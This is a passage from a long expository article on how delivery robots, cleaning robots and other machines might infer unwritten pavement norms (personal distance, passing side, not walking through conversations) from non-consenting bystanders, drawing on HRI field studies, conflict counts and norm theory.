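# Learning unwritten social norms from bystanders who never agreed to take part

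## Who the bystanders are and what an unwritten norm is

Delivery robots, cleaning robots, driverless cars and software agents carry out tasks for a customer or the company that runs them. They also affect people who ordered nothing, such as pedestrians, street workers, other drivers, or the person who receives an automated message. These people already follow many unwritten rules about how close to stand, on which side to pass and when to interrupt. Hardly any of those rules are in a form a machine can use, so engineers try to have machines infer them, mostly by watching people. The closest research field is human-robot interaction (HRI), and much of its evidence was gathered on pavements.

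Suppose a knee-high robot, 55 centimetres wide, is taking coffee from a café to a customer a few streets away, along a pavement 1.8 metres wide. Two people stand talking, one leaning against a shopfront and the other facing him. The robot would just fit through the gap between them, and there is a strip of about the same width by the kerb. Further on, a window cleaner has put up a ladder, and a wheelchair user is coming the other way. The ladder takes up 60 centimetres and the wheelchair 70, so together with the robot they need 1.85 metres, and somebody has to wait. The customer accepted terms of service in an app, but the two people talking, the window cleaner and the wheelchair user never agreed to anything.

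### Users, operators and bystanders

A user is the person or organisation whose instructions the machine carries out. The customer is a user because she chose the delivery point. The operator, the company that runs the fleet, is also a user and has far more say, because it decides how fast the robot drives and what it does when someone blocks the way. A bystander is a person affected by the machine's actions who neither uses it nor agreed to deal with it. The talkers, the window cleaner and the wheelchair user are all bystanders. A person's role depends on the encounter, so tonight's customer may well be a bystander tomorrow.

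The word "bystander" also applies indoors. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026) studies a robot tutor that has to criticise a learner's work while someone else can hear. The researchers measure the learner's embarrassment, and the bystander matters as an audience. On a pavement, the bystander is the one who loses a few seconds, makes extra effort or gets annoyed.

Jean Scholtz defined bystanders in 2003 as people who simply share the robot's environment, according to Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*. But the field still had no accepted term in 2020, according to IEEE RO-MAN's *SIERA24* (2024), the call for papers for a later workshop on the subject. That year, Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Sirkin and colleagues (2020) proposed "incidentally copresent persons", or InCoPs, in *The Forgotten in HRI*, a two-page plan for a one-day workshop.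 They argued that HRI had learned mainly from laboratory studies and should now include people who happen to be near a robot without seeking it out. Others soon adopted the term. Moesgaard, Hulgaard and Bodker (2022), in *Incidental encounters with robots*, applied it to people in more than three hundred outdoor encounters, and Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, use it for pedestrians, street workers and distant onlookers.

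Zeng and colleagues also explain why research on users applies poorly to bystanders. The standard Technology Acceptance Model predicts whether people will use a device from how useful and easy to use they find it, but passers-by aren't deciding whether to use the robot. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure "existence acceptance", a passive approval of the robot's presence. Their 345 survey participants in Germany and Japan looked at a picture of a cleaning robot and read a description of meeting it. Average acceptance was 5.74 out of 7 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan. These scores are high, but nobody had to step around the robot, so they don't show how people would react to it on the street. Pelikan and colleagues also warn against inferring acceptance from behaviour on the street, since people may make room for a robot without accepting it.

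Pelikan and colleagues also object to the word "incidentally". After filming delivery robots in two English towns, they concluded that people on a street are incidental only from the designer's point of view. The window cleaner and the people talking are busy with their own activities, and the robot is the newcomer. They prefer the term "members of the street". They are also wary of using "bystander" as a fixed role, because it leaves out what any competent pedestrian sees at once, which is that the window cleaner is working and people should walk around him.

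This seems right as a description of street life. We still need a word to distinguish people who have not agreed to the machine from those who have, and "bystander" will do as long as nobody takes it to mean an idle onlooker. *Beyond the User* (Dobrosovestnova, Babel and Pelikan, 2025) addresses both concerns by distinguishing the settings in which people meet a robot: as part of a service, as something else moving along the street, or as a matter of public debate. The window cleaner meets it on the street, but he would enter the public debate if he wrote to the council.

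Agreement to take part is also a better test of who is a bystander than intention to engage. *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025) defines bystanders as people with no prior intention to engage with the robot. But a child who runs up to block its wheels may have intended to engage with it without agreeing to take part. According to MassRobotics' *Public-Facing Robots in Shared Spaces*, participants in a September 2025 workshop in Boston said that most existing rules treat robots as products, vehicles or pilots, and so fail to account for the "non-consenting members of the public" around them.

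### What makes a rule a social norm

Strangers manage to share 1.8 metres of pavement because each has a fair idea of what the others will do and what they would resent. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Grammar of Society*, builds her account of social norms out of these two ideas. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. On the definition in her first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, R is a social norm in P if enough people know that the rule exists and applies to S, and prefer to follow it provided that

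- they believe that enough others follow R in situations like S (she calls this an empirical expectation), and
- they believe that enough others think they ought to follow R, and may punish them if they do not (a normative expectation).

For some people, believing that others think they ought to follow a norm is sufficient reason to follow it. Others need the prospect of a sanction. Each person also has her own threshold for how many other people are enough. A norm can exist in a place where few people currently follow it, because people prefer to follow it only under certain conditions, which may not hold.

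On this account, a walker who comes upon the two people talking will go around them if she believes that people generally do so and that these two would think it rude of her to walk between them. If she lost either belief, she might no longer prefer to go around. Pedestrians do seem to follow some rule like this. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, cite the sociologists Ryave and Schenkein, who observed that walkers avoid passing through groups of people walking together.

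What others think one ought to do matters because following a norm often requires a sacrifice. Bicchieri illustrates this with the two-player prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A player who cares only about her own payoff defects whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, cheating a cooperator third, and being cheated last. She does best by cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. The norm has therefore turned a conflict of interest into a coordination problem, and it lasts only as long as the expectations that support it. If Bicchieri is right, a robot that always takes the space people offer and never gives any back could weaken the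 courtesy it depends on.

People can follow a habit without any expectations about others. For example, people wear coats in winter because it is cold, and they would keep wearing them even if everyone else stopped.

A convention depends on what people expect others to do, and given those expectations, self-interest is enough to keep it going. Two pedestrians who meet head-on can pass if each keeps to their own left or each keeps to their own right, but they block each other if one keeps left and the other keeps right. In game theory, the two workable outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither person gains by departing from them alone. The convention is whichever equilibrium the population has settled on. A visitor from a city that keeps right has a selfish reason to keep left in a city where everyone else does.

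A law is a codified rule with formal penalties. A motorist on the wrong side of the road risks prosecution whatever other drivers think of her. The penalties for breaking a social norm, if any, are informal and range from gossip to open criticism.

Bicchieri admits that these boundaries blur in real life. Driving on the left or the right is a convention that the law also enforces, and because drivers who ignore it endanger other people, those people blame them, as they would for breaking a norm. Bicchieri expects conventions to become more like norms wherever breaking them harms someone else. The side a robot passes on may therefore be a matter of convenience on an empty pavement but closer to an obligation when it passes someone in a wheelchair.

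Some pavement norms concern attention more than position. The sociologist Erving Goffman used the term "civil inattention" for the way strangers in public glance at each other briefly and then look away. Glancing acknowledges the other person's presence, and looking away shows no special curiosity about them.

In *Civil inattention*, Arminen and Heino (2023) timed those glances in a Finnish city. A woman with a hidden camera on her chest walked a set route in ordinary clothes, then in a sun hat and dark glasses that hid her face, then in an abaya and niqab, and the researchers analysed 100 passings for each outfit. The median civil glance lasted 60 milliseconds, about two frames of ordinary video. Breaches such as long stares were ten times as common when she wore the conspicuous clothes. So part of the norm depends on signals that a robot's camera could easily miss, and people do not extend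 the norm equally. A machine that learned from these pedestrians how much attention to pay to whom would learn their discrimination as well as their courtesy. Present-day robots also do not return the glance. *Encounters with indoor delivery robots*, a study that filmed a fleet of these robots in an office building, argues that such meetings involve very little mutual engagement, even where people appear to treat the robot as a social being.

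Bicchieri's definition makes norms hard to learn by watching, because both of her conditions are beliefs and a camera records only positions. Prohibitions are the hardest to learn this way. When everyone obeys the rule against staring at strangers, there is no staring to film, and the footage looks the same whether people think staring is wrong or have no interest in doing it. Bicchieri concludes that one has to find out what people believe and expect. Asking them has limits too, because people follow many of these rules automatically and seldom notice them until somebody breaks one.

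### What the planner does with the customer's order

The part of a robot's software that chooses its path is the planner. Several times a second, a typical planner compares possible paths for the next few seconds. It gives each path a number by means of a formula, the cost function, and sends the robot along the path with the lowest number. A very simple cost function for the coffee delivery might be

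cost = seconds taken + 1,000 × probability of a collision.

Suppose the straight line between the two talkers takes 4 seconds, the strip along the kerb takes 6, and each route carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of touching somebody. That risk adds 1 to each route, so the totals are 5 and 7, and the robot drives through the conversation. The formula counts the customer's time and everybody's interest in not being hit, but it has no term for interrupting the talkers. Two lamp posts the same distance apart would give the same result. Pelikan and colleagues observed much the same thing on the pavement, where robots treated street workers similarly to other objects.

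Leaving the conversation out of the formula gives it a weight of zero. Better collision avoidance would not help, since the robot in the example hits no one. Brown and colleagues, who filmed cleaning robots at a large European airport, discuss the same shortfall in machines that can avoid collisions but do not fit smoothly into a public space. One remedy is to add a penalty of 5 to any path that cuts through a conversation. The straight line then has a total penalty of 10 and the kerb still has 7, so the robot goes round. Knowing that the rule exists, that it holds in this town, and that the right figure is 5 rather than 1 or 50 is much harder than doing the arithmetic.

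Researchers first record real encounters and identify the norms in them, then gather enough data, lawfully, from people who never volunteered. A system can use this data to estimate how much a norm matters or to copy the behaviour directly, but its makers still have to judge whether people moved as they did because of a shared rule or because a machine was in their way. They can then include bystanders in the robot's objective and test how it treats them. The people who live and work on the street also have to decide whether to allow the robot there.

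## Recording what happens when robots meet passers-by

To judge which norms a robot kept or broke, researchers first need a record of what happened on the pavement. Traffic engineers count close calls, while sociologists film encounters and go through them second by second. Both groups have studied delivery robots from Starship Technologies, and they describe the street rather differently.

### Counting close calls

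Crashes are rare and people report them inconsistently, so a researcher who waited for robots to hit pedestrians would learn little in a week. Road-safety researchers count traffic conflicts instead. A traffic conflict is an encounter in which two road or pavement users come close enough in space and time that a collision was possible. A common measure of how close is post-encroachment time (PET), the seconds between one party leaving a shared point on the path and the other reaching it:

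PET = time the second party arrives − time the first party leaves.

Suppose the coffee robot cuts across in front of a pedestrian. It clears the point where their paths cross at 10.0 seconds in the video, and she reaches that point at 11.2 seconds. The PET is 1.2 seconds, below the danger threshold of 1.5 seconds, so this is a dangerous conflict even though they never touched.

Gehrke, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists*, applied this measure at Northern Arizona University, where Starship had put 30 robots on the paths. They fixed cameras to poles at ten busy sites, about three metres up, and recorded for five days in the autumn of 2021. They reviewed 187 hours of film from mealtimes and class changes, when robots and students were most likely to be out together. Reviewers looked for places where a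 robot's path and a person's path crossed within about five seconds, and noted when each passed. Two people checked every clip that contained a robot. If their values differed by more than a second, they watched the clip again until they agreed. The researchers left out encounters that a person had started on purpose.

That gave 201 interactions, nine of them with people who were neither walking nor cycling, such as e-scooter riders. The other 192 divide as follows.

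| PET | Severity class | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds or less | Dangerous conflict | 38 | 2 |
| Over 1.5 and up to 3 seconds | Moderate conflict | 54 | 12 |
| Over 3 and up to 5 seconds | Normal interaction | 77 | 9 |

Of the 192 encounters, 106 were conflicts, and 40 of those were dangerous. Twelve encounters, all with pedestrians, had a PET of zero, which meant that the person either collided with the robot or had part of their body directly above it, such as when stepping over it. The researchers did not count collisions separately, so there could have been anywhere from none to twelve.

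The team fitted an ordered logit, a statistical model that estimates how each circumstance shifts the odds of a more severe class. Three circumstances mattered. Encounters were more severe when the robot reached the shared point first, and when whichever party got there first swerved. They were less severe when the two were travelling in opposite directions, probably because people can see an oncoming robot in good time. When the paths cross and the first to arrive does not swerve, the chance of a dangerous encounter, calculated from the published coefficients, is about 7% if the person arrives first and about 30% if the robot does. If the robot arrives first but the two are instead meeting head-on, the chance is about 18%.

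Some robots probably do cut in front of people, but when the robot goes first, the person behind decides how closely to follow. In 14 of the 28 dangerous encounters where the robot arrived first, the pedestrian did nothing to avoid it. Gehrke and colleagues suggest that these pedestrians may not have noticed the robot, or may have judged that no crash was coming. PET can be the same for somebody who strolls across just behind a departing robot as for somebody who nearly walks into one.

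The cutoff for a dangerous encounter is also questionable. The researchers call their thresholds somewhat subjective and arbitrary, and took them from earlier research that included cyclists and turning cars. A robot travelling at four miles an hour, as these did, is about two metres past the shared point 1.2 seconds after crossing it. The team did not measure how closely pedestrians on the same paths passed one another, so nobody can tell whether a gap like that was unusual there.

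Their advice about where conflicts happen is partly convincing. They report that conflicts cluster where paths intersect and where paths are narrow. The site with the most conflicts had three paths joining it, but it was also 6.3 metres wide, the second widest of the ten, and width dropped out of the statistical model. Even the narrowest site, at 2.1 metres, was wider than the 1.8-metre pavement in the coffee example.

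Gehrke and colleagues also showed 522 people on the campus short videos of a pedestrian or cyclist dodging an oncoming robot with about one or three seconds to spare. Frequent customers of the delivery service tended to be more comfortable with the dodge, while people who had changed their path because of a robot were less comfortable. A company that asks only its customers how its robots behave on the pavement is therefore likely to get overly favourable answers.

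### Going through the film second by second

Pelikan and colleagues worked from far less footage, about 12 hours recorded over three days in Milton Keynes and Northampton. They ordered deliveries and followed the robot from the shop to the drop-off point, or followed other robots they came across. They filmed with a phone and an action camera at the same time to get a close view and a wide one. One of the team also spent a week observing robots in Tallinn, Estonia, to check what the others had seen. Their approach comes from ethnomethodology and conversation analysis, which study how people make their actions understandable to each other and how each action responds to the one before. Researchers using it replay a few seconds of video many times and ask what each person could see and what they did next.

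In one clip, a window cleaner sees a robot coming, stops work and makes room. A pedestrian would normally hurry through, but the robot slows down, perhaps because the gap has narrowed. The cleaner says "Come on, then", then "hurry up", and gives the robot a little kick. The cleaner had already given way and was waiting to get back to the window, but someone counting hostile acts might record the kick as robot abuse.

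Elsewhere, a restaurant worker setting out traffic cones around an open basement door holds one back and pulls a trolley in three times while a robot works out how to turn. Two people walking side by side fall into single file and squeeze past a lamp post. Another pedestrian twists sideways and lifts a bag out of the way. Each of these adjustments takes a few seconds at most, and people seldom remark on them.

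One encounter came closer to an injury. A pedestrian was walking behind a robot at the same speed when it drove over some floor markings. Its obstacle-avoidance routine made it brake so hard that its back wheels left the ground, putting it in the pedestrian's way. The pedestrian stopped short and threw out an arm for balance. Nothing on the street explained the robot's stop. Robot designers call motion legible when an onlooker can tell early where the robot is going, and this robot's motion was not legible.

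Brown and colleagues found similar problems indoors with the same method. They recorded six hours of video of two floor-cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, at a large European airport. They picked out 40 fragments and transcribed 22 shorter clips. The robots mostly avoided collisions, but they disrupted what people were doing.

In one clip a robot stops in the path of a couple and a mother with a child, and they stop too. After a few seconds they start to walk round it, but the robot sets off into the mother's new path, and she has to pull the child along almost at a run. Brown and colleagues use the term "halting problem" for people's inability to tell whether a stopped machine is letting them go first or is stuck. Pedestrians usually settle such things by adjusting to each other, but here the robot's next move made the people's adjustment useless.

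The other airport clips concern which people and things belong together. In one, a robot heads for the gap between the first and second people in a café queue. They move apart to let it through, but it stops, turns its wheel one way and then the other, and goes round them all. In another, a robot drives between a couple and the bags at their feet, then halts in front of a toilet door. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that each delay was short and that the airport considered the robots a success. But they also point out that the small frustrations added up, and that cleaners had to supervise the robots and sometimes manually drive them out of a crowd.

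These studies give little evidence of how often such things happen, because both teams chose clips that were instructive. The people filming were also part of the scene, so the window cleaner's "come on, then" may have been a joke shared with the researcher holding the camera.

### Why a conflict count misses the effort

Pelikan and colleagues use the term "accommodation work" for the effort bystanders make so that a robot can get through, such as stepping aside, waiting or moving objects. Operators describe the robots as autonomous, but many of the deliveries depend on this work.

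Conflict counts are a poor way to detect accommodation work, because the work prevents the conflict. The earlier and more considerately people make room for a robot, the safer it appears. The pedestrian who reached the shared point at 11.2 seconds arrived 1.2 seconds after the robot had left it. If she had looked up earlier and slowed down, arriving at 13.5 seconds, the PET would have been 3.5 seconds and the encounter would have counted as a normal interaction. If she had waited longer and arrived at 15.5 seconds, the PET would have been 5.5 seconds and the encounter would have been excluded from the Arizona sample, so the data would not show the 4.3 seconds she gave up for the robot.

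The window cleaner would not be recorded either, since someone standing still has no path for the robot to cross. The couple who fell into single file might also be missed, once their path no longer crossed the robot's.

The Arizona researchers noted evasive movements separately from severity, and their notes support the sociologists. In the 77 pedestrian encounters classed as normal, 50 pedestrians swerved. Some of them would have swerved for another pedestrian too, but a planner who read only the severity classes would think nothing had happened in any of the 77 encounters.

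Planners already use such figures. Tan and Guan calibrated a simulation to the 201 Arizona interactions to help cities decide whether to give robots their own strip of pavement or regulate how they behave on a shared one. They ran more than 5,250 scenarios, on pavements from 1.8 to 4.2 metres wide. The narrowest is narrower than any site in Arizona, and people have the least room to step aside on a narrow pavement. A model calibrated to PET can estimate how often robots and people come close, but it needs other data to estimate how much of the spacing was due to the people rather than the robots.

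### Rare events and missing people

A longer study on ordinary city streets found bystanders who are rarely seen on a campus. The City of Pittsburgh piloted small robots from the company Kiwibot between June and December 2021. For *Sharing the Sidewalk*, Weinberg, Dwyer and colleagues (2023) watched 25 hours of robot operation over 16 visits and interviewed eight passers-by. The researchers sat at café tables or walked the neighbourhood, and avoided following the robots so that nobody would associate the team with them.

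Dogs caused some of the longest chains of disturbance. One woman's two small dogs barked and lunged at a robot, so she took them into the road to get past. A cyclist swerved round her, and two pedestrians behind her slowed down. A record limited to the robot and the nearest person would have left out the cyclist and both pedestrians. Children stopped the robots by standing in front of them. Once, a mother spent more than a minute trying to get four children moving again while the group blocked the pavement.

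Other people helped the robots. A woman lifted one out of a crack and patted it, and a construction worker held up a vacuum hose so that one could pass underneath. They had no way of knowing that the robot was probably empty. Residents placed nine real orders during the whole pilot, while Kiwibot generated about 1,400 simulated ones to produce more encounters. A builder may well have been right, then, when he complained that he had watched a robot go up and down all day without delivering anything.

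Weinberg and colleagues saw no collisions or near collisions in 25 hours. The pilot's log, however, contains 17 incidents involving outsiders, including one collision with a vehicle and one with a seated café customer, as well as seven people kicking a robot. The two records are consistent, because rare events can easily be missed in 25 hours. If collisions happen independently and at a steady rate, *n* hours without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*n* per hour. For 25 hours, that limit is about one collision every eight hours, which is far more than any city would tolerate.

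The researchers also rarely saw disabled people near the robots. They spoke to one woman in a wheelchair, who liked the robot's face and gave it five out of five for safety because it stopped until she had moved. Her view matters, but it comes from a single interview on a route chosen for its wide pavements. Members of a local disability task force told city officials that an hour was too long to leave a scooter blocking the pavement, and a stuck robot could block it too.

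Social media offer one way to find events that a small team would wait months to see. Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*, searched TikTok in November 2022 and kept 117 videos, along with 2,067 comments on them. They sorted the encounters into five situations in which poor communication caused trouble:

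- the robot cannot cope with an obstacle or a kerb
- it stops or turns for no visible reason
- it has to negotiate a junction
- it meets people at close quarters
- it breaks a convention or a regulation.

People slowed down or stopped to stare in 59 instances, changed course for the robot in 20, and stopped to let it by in eight. Someone helped in 13 of the 14 cases where a robot could not go on alone. In one video, three people chatting had to scatter. In another, an elderly woman on a mobility scooter had to stop and find a way round a robot, while a man stepped off into the road.

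These numbers cannot be treated as rates, because the researchers searched for "delivery robot" together with "lost" or "why", which favours robots in difficulty, and because people film what strikes them as odd. Pelikan and colleagues, who followed whole journeys, found that people mostly paid the robots little attention. The person filming was also often the person acting, as were six of the 20 who changed course.

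Some comments state what people think a robot ought to do, which footage of movement cannot show. Under the mobility-scooter video, two commenters argued that the robot should have given way. Two comments do not establish a norm, but they suggest a rule worth asking people about.

Danish researchers went beyond observation in a field study of more than three hundred outdoor encounters. They used breaching experiments, in which a researcher deliberately disturbs an everyday expectation to see how people respond. They also analysed what sort of thing passers-by took the robot to be, to work out how people with no stake in it made sense of it. Breaching can reveal prohibitions that ordinary footage would miss, but it also unsettles people who never agreed to be in an experiment.

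### An example from the freeway

Crash counts have the same gap. Suppose a driverless car tries to get around highway patrol cars that are holding back traffic at a freeway construction closure. If it hits nothing and nobody is hurt, the incident won't appear in a crash count.

The officers would have good reason to complain even if such cars rarely crashed. Drivers have a legal duty to stop for police, so the case is only partly about unwritten rules. But a driver first has to recognise that patrol cars ahead are a signal to wait, not slow traffic to overtake. Yu and colleagues found a real failure of this kind in a video of a delivery robot that drove past police tape into a crime scene.

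### A short observation protocol

The field guide that Weinberg and colleagues published is a good starting point, since it already covers the robot's speed, position and stops and whether it or the person changes path. Combined with the lessons of the other studies, it suggests logging the following for each encounter:

- when each party reaches and leaves any shared point, with no upper limit on PET
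- who first changed course, speed or activity, and how many seconds before they would have met
- what the person did, including small things such as lifting a bag, calling a dog or falling into single file
- what the person had been doing beforehand, such as talking, queuing or working
- how much time they lost, and whether anyone behind them had to react
- each stop the robot made, and whether a passer-by could have seen the reason
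- any contact, help, kick or remark, together with the ten seconds before it.

A week of recording at several sites, as in Arizona, is enough to collect a couple of hundred encounters on a busy campus. The recordings should cover the robots' full working day, and at least one site should be a narrow pavement. The team should also film the same places for a few hours without robots, because people swerve and wait for each other too. For the second-by-second analysis, some clips should be chosen at random so that the sample isn't limited to striking encounters. The team should return after a few months, when the novelty has worn off, and also record in bad weather, which the Pittsburgh pilot avoided. They should log collisions throughout the deployment. By the rule above, ruling out a rate of more than one collision per hundred hours would take 300 hours of robot operation without a collision.

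Averages hide what happens to the people least able to adapt, so observers should keep separate counts for wheelchair and mobility-scooter users, people with a white cane or guide dog, people with a stick or walking frame, children, people with dogs or pushchairs, groups, cyclists, and people working on the street. They should also separately count people who seek out the robot. The Arizona team left these people out, which makes sense when measuring accidental conflicts, but a child who blocks a robot still holds up everybody behind. Observers often have to guess age and disability from a distance, so the form should allow "unknown". They should also count everyone in these groups who uses the street, whether or not they meet a robot. Then, if no wheelchair user appears in the encounters, the total will show whether any were on the street.

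## Identifying the norms: distance, passing side and other people's conversations

A log of encounters can show that a pedestrian swerved, but not which rule she was following. She may have wanted more room, kept to the side people in her town usually pass on, or gone round two people who were talking. Researchers have mostly studied these rules one at a time, and they know much more about some than others.

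### How much room people want

Proxemics is the study of how people use and defend the space around them. Robot researchers have widely adopted the four zones that the anthropologist Edward Hall described in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966). Converted to metres, they are:

- intimate distance, up to 0.46 metres, at which people comfort each other or whisper
- personal distance, from 0.46 to 1.2 metres, the far end of which is about arm's length
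- social distance, from 1.2 to 3.7 metres, for impersonal business and casual gatherings
- public distance, beyond 3.7 metres, where people are no longer involved with each other.

Hall began by talking to the linguist George Trager from different distances. Trager stood still, and they measured the gap whenever both agreed that Hall's voice had shifted. This gave them eight distances, which Hall later reduced to four zones. He described the zones from observations and interviews with healthy middle-class adults, mainly from the north-eastern United States, many of them in business or the professions. He called the result a first approximation and warned that it did not represent even Americans in general. He also noted that people move closer together when it is noisy or dark.

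The zones mostly describe people who are interacting, whereas a delivery robot mostly just passes people. On the 1.8-metre pavement, a robot 55 centimetres wide and a pedestrian 50 centimetres wide can have at most 75 centimetres between them as they pass. That is within personal distance, so a robot that had to stay out of that zone could never pass anyone there. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, a dataset of robots and pedestrians recorded in five countries, warn that robots trained to keep a fixed minimum distance are likely to freeze in crowded or narrow places.

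Hall thought that culture mattered most to personal distance. *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) compared 8,943 people in 42 countries. Participants saw a drawing of two figures at the ends of a scale from 0 to 220 centimetres, imagined being one of them, and marked how close the other could come before a conversation became uncomfortable. For a stranger, the country averages ran from about 80 centimetres in Argentina to about 140 in Romania, according to the British Psychological Society. The United States had the 13th-shortest distance, about 35 inches (89 centimetres), according to MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017).

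These results do not fit Hall's division of cultures into "contact" and "noncontact" very well. He put Arab countries among the contact cultures, but Saudi Arabians wanted the third-largest distance from a stranger. Sorokowska and colleagues found that people in warmer countries let strangers come closer, by about 0.8 centimetres for each degree of average annual temperature. A ten-degree difference would explain only about 8 of the 60 centimetres between Argentina and Romania. The extremes are less certain than the overall variation, since the Romanian sample had only 56 people.

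The study recorded the distances people said they would prefer in a conversation, and Sorokowska and colleagues acknowledge that participants may behave differently in practice. A preference alone is also not a social norm. Somebody who prefers a distance of 140 centimetres may not believe that strangers ought to keep it, and Bicchieri's definition of a social norm depends on that belief.

Preferred distances also change with events. *COVID-19 and social distancing* (Croy, Heller and colleagues, 2024) compared a survey from two years before the pandemic with one from May and June 2021, using nearly 14,000 responses. Preferred distances had risen in every country, by 54% overall. They may have fallen again since, so a robot's designers need to know when their figures were collected as well as where.

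### How much room people give a robot

Recordings of people walking are closer to what a planner needs. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, 2026) used recordings from Lausanne, Austin, Stanford and Seoul to compare the room people leave around robots with the room they leave around each other. The robots in Austin mostly travelled at about 5.4 km/h, a brisk walking pace. Pedestrians there left up to 0.23 metres more around a robot than around another person when the area was fairly empty, 0.13 metres more at medium density and 0.05 metres more in a crowd. The Stanford robot stood still most of the time, and the difference there was small and inconsistent. The Seoul recordings had too few close encounters for us to conclude much.

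The Lausanne robot varied its speed the most. For each extra metre per second of robot speed, people kept about 0.4 metres further away at low and medium density, and 0.2 metres in a crowd. The same increase in another pedestrian's speed added 0.11 metres at most. People did not turn or brake more sharply for robots than for each other, which suggests that they made small adjustments early, most of which an observer would miss by counting only sudden swerves.

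Wojcikiewicz and colleagues do not claim that speed alone caused the gap, because the robots also differed in other ways. The Lausanne robot carried a rider, and the Austin robots looked more industrial than the rounded one at Stanford. Experiments cited in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) still support their interpretation, since participants wanted more passing distance from faster robots and felt less comfortable near them. The smaller gap in crowds probably reflects a lack of space, so it doesn't show that people in crowds mind a close robot less.

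Studies disagree about how a robot's appearance affects the distance people keep from it. People often want more space from taller or more human-like robots, according to research cited in *SensHRPS* (2025). But a meta-analysis of 27 studies, summarised by Wojcikiewicz and colleagues, found that the broad type of robot, the person's gender and who approached whom had small or inconsistent effects. Studies also measure distance in different ways, so their results are hard to combine. One of the lower figures comes from research cited in *Preferred Distance in Human–Drone Interaction* (2024), in which people kept 50 to 100 centimetres from a humanoid robot 121 centimetres tall. By comparison, people keep about a metre from a stranger when asking for directions.

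That metre is much the same whichever way the stranger is facing, but direction seems to matter with robots. In the two experiments in *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, robots passed people at various distances and on different sides. People were more comfortable when the robot kept further away and when it passed in front of them rather than behind. This matters for the window cleaner, because everything passes behind him.

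A robot also has to move aside at the right moment. *Look Further* (2026) tested this with ten people in a corridor while a hidden operator drove the robot. Participants liked the robot to start in the middle and then move to the side. They found it uncomfortably close when it moved aside at 6 metres, and some found it confusing when it did so at 10 metres, so the researchers chose 8 metres. A test of ten people in one straight corridor is enough to pick a starting value for a larger experiment, but not to establish a norm for pavements.

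### Which side to pass on

Passing side is a convention, so the better choice depends on what most other people do. Suppose a share *p* of walkers keep right when they meet someone head-on. A walker who keeps right then passes smoothly with probability *p*, and one who keeps left with probability 1 − *p*. If 70% keep right, keeping left fails in 70% of meetings and keeping right in 30%. Anyone who learns from experience will start keeping right, which raises *p* and gives the next person more reason to do the same. A small chance imbalance can start this process, so another country could just as easily have settled on the left.

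In *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009), Moussaïd, Helbing and colleagues studied how people in Bordeaux avoid each other and which side they pass on. They had 40 people walk along a hospital corridor 1.75 metres wide, almost the width of the pavement in the coffee example. Participants walked alone, then round someone standing still, then towards someone coming the other way. They slightly preferred to pass a standing person on the right, and the preference was much stronger when both people were moving. The researchers also filmed 2,670 pedestrians in a shopping street, where people walking in opposite directions formed separate lanes and kept right. The researchers suggest that the preference is a convention that spread because passing is easier for people who match the majority, but their experiments did not test how it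 arose.

Their mathematical model reproduces this with one small correction. When two walkers approach each other, the model uses the angle θ between their direction of approach and the line joining them. The correction replaces θ with θ + *Bε*, where *B* increases with the walkers' relative speed and *ε* is 0.005 for Bordeaux. A positive *ε* makes people favour the right, and a negative one, as in Japan, makes them favour the left. The rest of the model can stay the same, so a robot that had learned a great deal about avoiding people in France could still choose the wrong side in Tokyo.

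Some researchers think physical traits such as handedness also affect which side people choose. *Lane formation in an active particle model with chirality for pedestrian traffic* (2022) cites research in which right-handed people were more inclined to walk on the right of a corridor. But Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Go left or right?*, found no significant effect of handedness, gender or height when they had people cross a circle to the opposite point. About 70% of participants went right, and following the majority got people across more efficiently. Even if handedness has a slight effect, it can't explain why the preferred side differs between countries, since the proportion of right-handed people is similar everywhere.

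Watching people avoid objects is a poor way to learn which side people pass on locally. In *Experimental study on the evading behavior of individual pedestrians* (2019), between 17 and 20 of 32 participants in Japan went left round a box in a corridor, depending on the set-up. Even 20 out of 32 could easily be chance. This fits the Bordeaux result, where the preference was weak until two people had to coordinate. A team trying to identify the convention should therefore film people meeting each other.

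According to Marpally and colleagues, pedestrians prefer the right in the United States, Spain and Germany, and the left in Singapore, Japan and India. They present this as common knowledge, not a finding from their own recordings. Driving rules don't reliably predict which side pedestrians choose. Cars in Britain keep left, yet Moussaïd and colleagues cite evidence of pedestrians keeping right in some areas. *Collective Information Processing and Pattern Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (2010) reports that lanes of pedestrians filmed in London were also biased to the right.

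A robot with the wrong passing convention looks foreign and can also get in people's way. If it learned in Germany, it will move to its right when it meets a pedestrian in Tokyo. She will probably move to her left, toward the same edge of the pavement, and they will block each other. If both then try to correct, they may block each other again.

### Walking round other people's conversations

Distance and passing side both concern the person the robot is about to pass. The two people talking outside the shop also have a claim to the empty space between them. In *Invisible walls*, Terwilliger, Di Silvestri and colleagues (2026) call this space "interactional territory". They studied it in four field experiments with 4,911 people at the University of California, San Diego, placing actors on busy paths and recording who walked between them and who went round.

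In the first experiment, two actors stood either 5 or 10 feet apart (about 1.5 or 3 metres). They looked at each other or at their phones, and talked or kept silent. The researchers filmed 2,319 pedestrians and analysed 1,861, leaving out those who were never heading for the actors and those whose gender they could not judge. In the second experiment, the researchers varied which way the actors' bodies faced and analysed 686 pedestrians. In the third, they placed one actor in front of an information sign or a mural and analysed 874 pedestrians.

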